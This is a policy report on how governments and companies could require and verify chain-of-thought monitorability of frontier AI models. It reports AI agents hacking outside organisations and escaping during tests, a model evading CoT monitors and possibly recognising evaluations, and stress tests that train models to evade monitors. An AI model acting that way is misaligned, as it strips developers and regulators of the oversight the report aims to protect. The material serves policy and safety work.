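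The rules may also fail to cover models that never reach the market. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Code requires signatories to manage risks during development, but the Model Report isn't due until release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

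### Britain can test a model but not stop it

UK AISI examines monitorability more directly than the EU Code requires. It tested Astra's no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, but only by agreement with OpenAI. AISI has no legal right to see a model before release and no power to delay the release.

The voluntary arrangement has some advantages. A developer may share sensitive material more readily with testers who can't use it to block a product. AISI has had access that few outsiders get, such as when it tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. AISI can also try out new tests quickly, because no developer's right to sell a model depends on the results.

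But the developer controls what AISI sees and for how long. AISI ran short of time with Astra. An independent evaluator working under the EU Code could cite the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate, but AISI has to negotiate for time. A worrying result matters only if the developer acts on it or publication puts pressure on the company. OpenAI included AISI's figures in the system card and released Astra anyway.

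### What the American state laws leave out

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk. The law covers some harms that monitoring could help prevent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model causing mass casualties or enormous damage by evading its developer's control. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Developers must also report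 certain incidents in which a model deceives them to defeat monitoring.

Even so, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to measure monitorability. A developer could write that it manages loss of control by testing for dangerous capabilities and limiting what its agents can access. If it did those things and reported them, it could comply without mentioning the CoT. It could also release a model that was far harder to monitor than its last one and omit this from its transparency report, as long as its framework promised nothing about monitorability and the report didn't mislead anyone.

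The law also gives developers a reason not to make specific promises about monitorability, because they can face fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules at least three times this year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework from May provides for risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra, but it assessed both against the older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

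The May framework doesn't expressly promise to publish each model's tier, which gives OpenAI some room to argue. But it does commit OpenAI to documenting the results of its risk assessments in the reports that California requires, and a reader would reasonably expect those results to include the tier. An earlier dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, was also about wording. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its policy required extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the text was "ambiguous". If a company's promises about monitorability were equally vague, officials would struggle to prove that it had broken them.

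SB 53 was also too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the outcome a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

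New York and Illinois have followed California's approach with laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer could probably comply with these laws too while saying nothing about monitorability. The Institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing a particular monitorability test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report whatever monitorability results they have.

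### What companies require of themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy at issue in the Midas Project's complaint, also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. It makes monitorability part of two of its three loss-of-control tiers:

- A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert. It can also reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including by evading CoT monitoring.
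- A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

Astra may already meet much of the description of Tier 2. In OpenAI's tests, it often evaded monitors that read only the CoT, but its sabotage almost never got past a sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions. It is a matter of judgement whether that counts as reliably avoiding detection "across a variety of evaluation methods", and OpenAI hasn't published its own judgement.

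It is also unclear what would follow from a Tier 2 rating, because the framework doesn't attach particular safeguards to each loss-of-control tier. OpenAI commits more generally not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and decides for itself what is acceptable. It calls most loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and expects they may change substantially.

The tiers also combine the ability to evade monitoring with a high level of general skill, so a moderately capable model could accidentally lose its readable reasoning during training and still stay in Tier 1. After testing Astra, OpenAI promised to limit any further decline. That promise is closer to a true monitorability condition, but OpenAI can revise it.

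The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an initial safeguard against deception. It added that a model able to reason in ways people can't monitor might need further safeguards, which researchers had yet to develop. The framework treats monitorability as a condition for relying on one safeguard, but it doesn't commit the company to holding back a model whose reasoning people can't monitor.

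Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Safeguards against loss of control were especially weak, and most companies described open research questions instead of making the commitments the reviewers had looked for. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

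The researchers wanted each framework to specify how effective a model's safeguards must be once the model reaches a certain level of danger, and to commit the company to pausing if they fall short. Monitorability fits this scheme well. For example, a company could commit that once a model could sabotage software as well as an expert, a monitor would have to catch at least 95% of its sabotage. But companies had least to learn from one another about analysing and evaluating risk, the area that covers these commitments. A company that had adopted the best practice of all twelve would still have scored only 28% there, compared with 75% on governance.

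These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which promotes this style of risk management, and they took their criteria from a framework SaferAI had helped develop. They scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and they finished before OpenAI published its loss-of-control tiers. The results still matter for monitorability because both SB 53 and the EU Code rely heavily on companies' written commitments. Some companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if every developer's models became harder to monitor, each could conclude that its own were no worse than the rest.

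| Rule | What it requires on monitorability | Who sees the answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Report material changes, such as a less legible CoT, and test any monitoring that the case for release depends on | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | The AI Office can demand documents, test the model and seek changes, but no score blocks release |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nothing specific | The public sees frameworks and transparency reports, and officials receive incident reports | In California, up to $1 million per violation, including of a developer's own framework |
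| UK AISI testing | Nothing, but AISI runs tests if the developer agrees | AISI and the developer, and the public if they publish | None in law |
| OpenAI's framework | Assess whether a model can evade CoT monitoring, as part of its loss-of-control tier | OpenAI, and the public if it publishes the tier | No deployment if OpenAI judges the remaining risk unacceptable |

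## What form could a requirement take, and when should it apply?

No rule in force requires a model to reach a set monitorability score. A government could go further by requiring developers to publish their monitorability results, report on designs that hide reasoning, or argue that their oversight is adequate. It could also block the release of any model that fails a test. Stricter requirements give the government more control but rely more on measurements that are still uncertain.

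### Publishing the results

The most detailed plan for disclosure began as a July 2026 workshop paper by Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They proposed four indicators and asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought (CoTs). In a November update, Davies and Bearman made access a separate indicator and added details of the model's architecture, because a model can keep writing a CoT after its reasoning has stopped depending on it. They also audited what the three leading American developers had disclosed by mid-October.

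| Indicator | Question | What the developer provides | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Does the model need a CoT for complex reasoning? | Raw CoTs and design details, for qualified outsiders | All partial |
| Naturalness | Can a person read the CoT? | An average legibility score for each type of task | All partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the CoT reflect the model's reasoning? | Scores on several kinds of test | All partial |
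| Detection | Does the monitor catch harmful behaviour? | The share of staged harmful acts that escape it | All partial |
| Uplift | Does reading the CoT help the monitor? | Results with actions alone, the CoT alone and everything | All full |

Each indicator depends on the one before it, so the earliest one to drop suggests where the problem began. If a model's CoT turned into gibberish, naturalness would fall, and then detection would probably fall too.

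Uplift is easy to misread. In Baker and colleagues' study, it was 53 points for one kind of cheating and only 17 for the other, so Davies and Bearman are right to want separate figures for each threat. Readers also need the detection figure, because low uplift can mean either that the CoT has become useless or that the monitor already catches nearly everything from the model's actions.

Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how informative it is and whether outsiders can verify it. Access to the CoT scored highest, with 22 out of 25. The amount of training pressure on the CoT scored only 12, despite full marks for informativeness, because outsiders can't check it and companies guard their training methods. The final list is therefore more useful for detecting a fall in monitorability than for explaining it. The scores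 reflect the judgement of two people, who consulted about ten other researchers, and the scale's middle values were undefined.

The audit found that no developer reports on every indicator, but that each indicator has been reported on by at least one developer. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all of them is feasible. That is slightly generous, since a partial mark typically means that a developer covered only one method or type of task, published the result outside its system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Developers also use different methods, so readers can't rank them by their results.

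Access to raw CoTs has some precedent. Several developers shared theirs with METR for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, and Google DeepMind says it may do so where an evaluation needs it. Anthropic is willing in principle to share highly relevant details of a model's architecture with evaluators, but warns that such details could easily leak.

These disclosures remain voluntary. OpenAI has promised to include monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, but only as long as CoT monitorability "remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. It could therefore stop reporting just as monitorability collapsed. A legal duty to report would prevent this, though it would not have prevented the release of GPT-6 Astra.

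### Tracking designs that hide reasoning

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to do three things:

- **Report on designs.** Companies would publish the opaque serial depth of their models and have an outside body verify the figures. Ideally they would also reveal whether their agents can pass internal numbers to one another.
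- **Share evidence.** About every six months, outside experts would examine a company's unredacted monitorability results, run their own experiments and publish what they found, apart from trade secrets.
- **Publish a policy.** Each company would name the designs that it thinks could hide much more reasoning, the evidence that would clear them, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. It would also give a rough idea of how much it is investing in such designs.

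The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best model that was public six months earlier, including prototypes that a company never plans to sell. Redwood Research points out that a company can abandon a design more easily early in its research than later.

The outside body might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research suggests that the body could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Interviews could probably establish whether a model runs its layers twice or two hundred times, but they would be a poor way to check the exact number.

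Redwood Research also suggests comparing a model's no-CoT capability with its overall capability. Suppose each 10-point rise on a general capability index has so far come with a 6-point rise in the no-CoT score, and a new design then raises the overall score by 5 points and the no-CoT score by 9. At the past rate, the no-CoT score would have risen by only 3, so the design has added three times as much hidden reasoning as expected. A regulator could object to the extra 6 points without objecting to progress in general.

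Redwood Research recommends stress tests of increasing strength. Testers give an agent an ordinary task and a malicious side task, and see whether it can complete the side task without a chain-of-thought monitor catching it. They start with a simple instruction to evade the monitor, then search for a better prompt, and finally train the model to evade it. The training matters because a model might deliberately do badly on the simpler versions.

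If a rule like this had been in force, outsiders would probably know by now whether Astra uses looped layers. Knowing that would have explained only part of the decline, since OpenAI doesn't think architecture caused Astra's greater control over its CoT. The experiments are meant to help explain the rest by covering training methods as well as designs. None of this would stop a company from releasing a model.

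### Making the developer prove its case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the requirement took this form, the developer would have to persuade a reviewer that its oversight is adequate, but could choose how.

A case for a coding agent might have four steps:

1. Serious sabotage would take a lot of reasoning.
2. The model can't do that much reasoning without writing it down.
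3. The monitor would recognise a plan for sabotage in the text.
4. The alarm would stop the agent in time.

The developer could support step 2 with no-CoT tests, step 3 with staged sabotage and step 4 with drills. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each step, and the doubts are unrelated. The reviewer's confidence in the whole argument is then only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

Suppose the developer also requires a person to approve any change to important systems, and that this stops nine in ten of the attempts that get past the monitor. Together, the two safeguards would stop about 98% of attempts. A developer with a less monitorable model can therefore compensate with other safeguards. The gain would be smaller if the same deception could fool both the monitor and the person.

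A safety case also takes into account that monitorability scores can be misleading. In a discussion of *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*, its author argues that a model that invents reasons for its answers might score badly, yet monitoring could still prevent a catastrophe if the model had to produce readable reasoning before causing one. Conversely, a model with a good score might be using a hidden code that the test can't detect.

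In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it would be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI has since described monitorability as "a core pillar" of its own safety cases.

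But reviewers have no agreed way to judge such a case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A reviewer might receive 200 pages of plausible argument and have no clear grounds for rejecting it. This is a good reason to require disclosure first, so that researchers have evidence they can use to develop the standards.

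Shah and Dragan's proposal for developers that move away from CoT covers a narrower case, which would be easier to judge. The reviewer would compare two models on one property and wouldn't have to decide whether either was safe overall.

OpenAI would probably have argued that Astra's better behaviour made up for its reduced monitorability. The reviewer would then have had to decide how far to trust the behaviour tests, since Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

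### Blocking release

Only a gate stops a developer that is willing to publish a bad result and release the model anyway. It also does the most damage if the threshold is wrong, either by blocking a useful model or by passing a dangerous one.

OpenAI now supports something like a gate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and, at each one, have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on monitorability, but has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

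The proposal applies to the development of more capable models, so it would take effect earlier than a requirement at release. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that doing so hurt its competitive position. A company in that position has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but that doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

### How much force would each design need?

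Any of these designs could be voluntary or compulsory. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compare voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and say the choice depends on the size of the monitorability tax.

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the report's authors, explains that a government could regulate all sufficiently advanced models or refuse to buy any below a certain level of monitorability. If it feared that development would move abroad, it might need an international agreement. The author considers such an agreement difficult but possible if the United States and China both come to see CoT monitoring as essential to safety.

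A government could require monitorability in the models it buys, an option that deserves more attention than it gets. It could do this without new powers over what companies sell to everyone else. American national security agencies must already ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "controllable", and a monitorability test would be one way to check. But a procurement requirement would do little to restrain a developer that could do without government contracts.

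The post also reports an informal survey by the IAPS team, which asked technical AI safety people how much more efficient models would be if they reasoned in internal numbers instead of text, by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. The median answer was ten times, but answers varied hugely. The author suspects that coordination would fail if the gain were more than about three times, so if the median is right, a voluntary agreement probably wouldn't last. But respondents were guessing about systems that didn't yet exist at the frontier, and about models with no CoT at all, which is a more extreme change than anything reported about Astra.

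A temporary rule might also backfire. If developers held back for a few years and the agreement then collapsed, they could all apply their computing power to the new designs at once. If ordinary progress makes AI three times as efficient each year, a sudden tenfold gain would equal about two years of progress. The author still leans towards preserving CoT but is "pretty undecided". Redwood Research's tracking would help by giving governments some idea of how large a jump to expect.

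### A sample criterion

All the numbers in this criterion are invented. A regulator would need real data to choose them.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Agents that can work for more than an hour without a person's approval |
| Test suite | Private coding and office tasks on which testers can confirm misconduct without reading the CoT. Testers collect 1,000 runs with misconduct and 1,000 honest runs. A standard monitor reads the actions and the raw CoT. |
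| Allowed decline | The monitor's catch rate can be at most 5 percentage points lower than for the developer's previous model. It must also be at least 85%, with false alarms on no more than 2% of honest runs. |
| Margin of error | Testers must be 95% confident that the decline is within the 5-point limit. If the result is unclear, the developer can pay for more runs. |
| Exemption | A model that fails can still pass if the developer's own oversight, using any evidence it likes, meets the same limits on the same tasks. |
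| Consequence | Until the model passes, the developer can sell it only for uses in which a person approves every important action. |

The 85% minimum is there because a limit on decline alone would let monitorability fall a little with each release. Four declines of 5 points would lower the catch rate from 94% to 74%.

Suppose the monitor caught 940 of the 1,000 cases for the developer's previous model. The developer now submits model A, and the monitor catches 930. The measured decline is 1 point, and the margin of error is

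1.645 × √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points. (The multiplier 1.645 gives 95% confidence in one direction, since the testers only need to rule out a large decline.) The true decline is therefore probably no more than 2.8 points, and model A passes. The table compares it with two other models. The monitor wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 honest runs for each of them, which is within the limit.

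| Model | Cases caught | Measured decline | Largest plausible decline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 930 | 1 point | 2.8 points | Pass |
| B | 860 | 8 points | 10.2 points | Fail |
| C | 905 | 3.5 points | 5.5 points | Unclear |

Model C's measured decline is within the 5-point limit, but the testers can't rule out a decline above it. If they ran 4,000 cases for both C and the previous model and the catch rates stayed the same, the largest plausible decline would fall to 4.5 points and C would pass. If the regulator instead had to prove that the decline was more than 5 points, C would pass without further testing and B would still fail.

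The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers want. With only 200 cases per model, even A would narrowly fail, so this rule gives its developer a reason to support thorough testing. Under the opposite rule, a developer with a bad model would benefit from a small, noisy test.

The developer of model B applies for the exemption. It adds a tool that reads the model's internal signals and another that checks which files the agent opens. Together with the original monitor, they catch 890 cases. That is a measured decline of 5 points, but the true decline could be as high as 7, so the testers refuse the exemption. The developer can now sell B only for supervised work while it tries to improve the model's monitorability. It might use Anwar and colleagues' method, which needs no monitor and so avoids training the model to fool one. In their experiments, though, the method recovered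 only part of the monitorability the models had lost.

The criterion would be hard to apply to a model that rarely misbehaves. Testers would have to tell it to misbehave, as in Redwood Research's stress tests, and compare it with an earlier model given the same instructions.

The choice of tasks could matter more than the threshold. Based on OpenAI's results, Astra would probably fail a suite made up mostly of tasks that test for hidden underperformance but might pass one made up of sabotage tasks.

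### Why release may be too late

Most product testing happens before sale because customers face most of the danger. METR argues that powerful AI is different because it can harm the public before anyone buys it. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while still in training. METR thinks testing before release is probably necessary but not enough, and wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely inside the company.

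Several incidents in 2026 support this. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies in tests that lacked the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions. OpenAI had also deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the safety evaluations companies publish may not represent how they have used their models.

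Astra may also have been dangerous before its release. On 18 August, sixteen days before the launch, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A check at release would not have covered the weeks when only OpenAI had the model. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

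Tying a duty to release also affects how well people carry it out, because many teams are working towards one launch date and are under pressure to quickly finish anything that could delay it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and Astra on 3 September, eight weeks apart. The EU Code's 20 business days for evaluations would take up half of that gap. Either the release is delayed or the testers do less, as UK AISI did with Astra.

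A strict requirement at release could make things worse if a company responded by not releasing its best model. The company could still use the model for its own research, and the public would know less about it.

### Four times to check

| Timing | What testers can examine | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The design, including its opaque serial depth | The company can still change course cheaply | Nobody knows yet how training will affect the CoT |
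| Before wide internal use | The trained model | Covers agents with access to the company's own systems | Outsiders can't easily tell when internal use begins |
| At release | The finished product | The date is public and hard to dispute | Comes after internal use and encourages rushed work |
| At fixed intervals | All of a company's leading models, including prototypes | Doesn't hold up any launch | A new model may run for months before the next report |

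A single check before training would miss evidence that emerges later. Testers can calculate a model's depth from its design, but they can measure its no-CoT capability only after pretraining, and see how well it controls its CoT only as reinforcement learning proceeds. This makes OpenAI's idea of requiring documentation before a run continues sensible, because the developer could still return to an earlier version of the model.

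The strongest case is for a gate before wide internal use, because an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the company's code, the weights of other models and the monitoring system itself. But a rule would have to define "wide", perhaps by the number of employees using the model or by what its agents can access. The regulator would also need to know that the model existed. Companies would worry about leaks, so the regulator could receive the results immediately and publish them a few months later.

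Even this check can't prevent every danger, because testers have to run a model to test it. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so the earliest tests need strong containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards by stage, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. A regulator could use the same stages and require a monitorability test before a model leaves isolation.

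Regular reports avoid the rush before a launch, but they can miss a sudden change. If a company reports every six months, a new model waits three months on average for its first report. If the company releases a model every eight weeks, three could appear between reports. This delay is acceptable when each model differs only slightly from the last and the existing safeguards have some safety margin. But a half-yearly report on Astra's predecessor would have given little warning of Astra's jump in no-CoT capability.

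Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each release. Redwood Research would keep to an interval of about six months but might add a review when a new design or training method sharply increases a leading model's opaque serial depth. A similar trigger based on no-CoT capability would have caught that jump even if Astra's opaque serial depth had barely changed.

Testing a model before wide internal use can also shorten the review at release. Reviewers then only have to confirm that the company is selling the same model, with the same monitoring switched on, and repeat the tests affected by any later training. That could take days instead of weeks, which would make it harder for a company to argue that the review was delaying its launch.

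## Which bodies could set the criteria?

Someone would have to choose the numbers in a criterion like the sample one. Security agencies, the standards agency NIST, developers and Congress are all plausible candidates, but none is well placed to do everything a release rule involves.

### Four separate jobs

Model B in the sample criterion failed because its catch rate had fallen too far. Someone had to set the limit, someone had to run the test, and someone then had to decide that the developer could sell B only for supervised work. If the developer objects that the testers used an unsuitable monitor, someone also has to hear the appeal.

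One body could do all four jobs, but it would struggle to find its own mistakes. Testers who wrote the rule are unlikely to conclude that it measures the wrong thing, and an official who has promised a launch date has a reason to treat an unclear result as a pass.

The table gives a rough assessment of the candidates. "Secrets" covers both classified information and trade secrets, such as raw chains of thought (CoTs).

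| Body | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Strong on hacking, with no public record on monitorability | Independent of developers but not of the president | Full access to classified material | Fast | Weak |
| Federally funded research centres | Strong on cybersecurity and testing | Take no money from developers but depend on a government sponsor | Secure sites and existing defence contracts | Fairly fast, though they add a step | Indirect, through the sponsor |
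| NIST and CAISI | Strong, but with a small budget | Under the Commerce Department | Some classified access, and trade secrets by agreement | Depends on funding | Can publish drafts and take comments |
| Developers | Strongest | Conflict of interest | Hold the raw CoTs | Fastest | Weak |
| Congress | Limited | Independent of the president, but open to lobbying | Can demand both kinds | Slow | Strongest |
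| Courts | Limited | Strong | Can examine both kinds in private | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Usually publish their reasons |

The body best suited to write a cyber benchmark may not be the best one to write a monitorability criterion. A test of hacking ability may draw on classified knowledge of real weaknesses and attackers, while a monitorability test mainly requires the model's raw CoT and a record of its actions, which the developer holds.

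### Security agencies

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 has the Director of the NSA both set the standard and judge which models meet it. Liu argues that this makes the review less credible because no outsider with technical expertise can catch an error.

The order concentrates power slightly less than that, because the Director has to consult other offices. IAPS points out that officials also have to consult NIST about the threshold. But a duty to consult doesn't give those offices a veto, and they all belong to the executive branch, so Liu's objection mostly stands.

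Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These organisations work for the government under long-term agreements, and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors. Agency officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

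The centres have some advantages. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The ones Liu names already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable.

But a centre that depends on the Defense Department for most of its work isn't independent of that department. If senior officials badly wanted to use a model, or to punish its developer, the centre would be in an awkward position. Its report would restrain them only if someone else, such as a congressional committee, could read it. The arrangement would work better if the centre sent its findings to Congress and the agencies at the same time.

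Liu also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to models. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a water company could check whether it qualified.

The case for having the NSA set monitorability criteria is weak. The agency could contribute valuable scenarios, such as an agent secretly sabotaging military software. But the methods for assessing monitorability are new and need open criticism, which a classified process would prevent. The NSA also conducts cyber operations, so it may want to use some of the models it assesses.

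A security agency could instead have power only in an emergency. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power covers only the third of the four jobs. It would be useful if an agent were already attacking a power grid, but a fall in monitorability is a warning about future harm and would rarely count as an emergency.

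### NIST and CAISI

NIST is used to writing standards in public, and its testing body, CAISI, already evaluates frontier models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that the United States should make vetting mandatory, as it does for cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and keep any model that fails off the market. Sexton considers two ways to organise the vetting, one of which is to let CAISI decide.

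A government agency can get classified information more easily than a private auditor can, and everyone would know who was responsible. Sexton also sees two drawbacks. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months. And giving the executive branch authority over releases would make it easier for the White House to interfere.

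The Fable 5 case illustrates the second problem. Sexton writes that the June order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order. Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. Nothing proves that it was, but outsiders can't rule it out because officials applied no published standard to both models.

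House members of both parties wrote to the administration to ask why it had acted and whether other companies should expect the same. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the administration had given no official explanation. A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards. Asked whether there would be public rules for the whole industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The framework that officials completed in August was secret.

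CAISI could write a monitorability criterion, but its technical skill would count for little if another office could overrule it without giving reasons. A law could require CAISI to publish its finding on each model, and require any official who departed from that finding to explain why. De Mooy reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which suggests that publication would have to be a legal duty.

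#### How far would $15 million go?

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models reliably and systematically. For this figure, the memo cites a May 2026 article by Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis for the Institute for Progress, another think tank, rather than a budget document. The article predates the executive order, so the figure is best treated as an estimate of CAISI's budget before the new review began.

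CAISI's estimated budget is small compared with the work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits. CAISI's whole budget would cover the computing for about 37 investigations of that size, with nothing left for staff. The department's export-control bureau, which issued the June directive, has $122 million for enforcement and has asked for $301 million, according to S&P Global. On these figures, the department spends about eight times as much on enforcing export controls as on its AI testing body.

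Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI. The conservative America First Policy Institute and an early House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed the same amount, so the idea has support from both parties. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also favours "strengthening public institutions to conduct pre-deployment evaluations".

Money alone may not solve the staffing problem, because AI companies can pay far more than the civil service. A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. Such a centre can compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. Its work would include developing ways to measure and evaluate AI models.

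This would also make it easier to separate two of the jobs, with NIST writing the monitorability criterion and the laboratory running the tests. Each would have a reason to point out the other's mistakes. But both would still depend on the Commerce Department, so this would do little to reduce political control.

Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, has kept further away from rule-making. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to work out good practice with developers, which might later inform formal standards, and that it is not seeking to impose requirements on them. NIST could develop a monitorability test in the same way, and would probably get more candid technical help if developers didn't expect every suggestion to become a legal duty. The risk is that developers would strongly influence the methods before anyone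 had set a threshold.

### The developers

Developers know more about monitorability than anyone else because they have the raw chains of thought, the training records and the results of their own monitoring. OpenAI wrote the leading test suite and found many of its flaws. Any outside body would need developers' help to write a sensible criterion.

Developers also have a lot to gain from a weak criterion. Whether a model like GPT-6 Astra passed could depend on the mix of tasks, so a developer that chose the tasks could often choose the result without falsifying anything. This is a good reason to be wary of the White House accord under which companies would set their own minimum standards for AI oversight.

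#### What Anthropic proposed

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how it would work:

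1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The developer can pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has to report it to the department within 72 hours.
3. To block a model, the department has to petition a federal court and make the case itself. No other agency or official can suspend a model.
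4. The department has to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm has to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the final wording, this could stop a state from requiring developers to publish their monitorability results.

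Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, called Anthropic's draft much weaker. He thought it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI objected that evaluators wouldn't need a licence. He expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

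There is a reasonable case for involving a court. A judge would have asked for evidence before approving the June order against Anthropic, and would have given reasons. Courts can also act quickly, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order, usually for up to 14 days, without first hearing the other side. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this protection, but it would also benefit any other company that angered a president.

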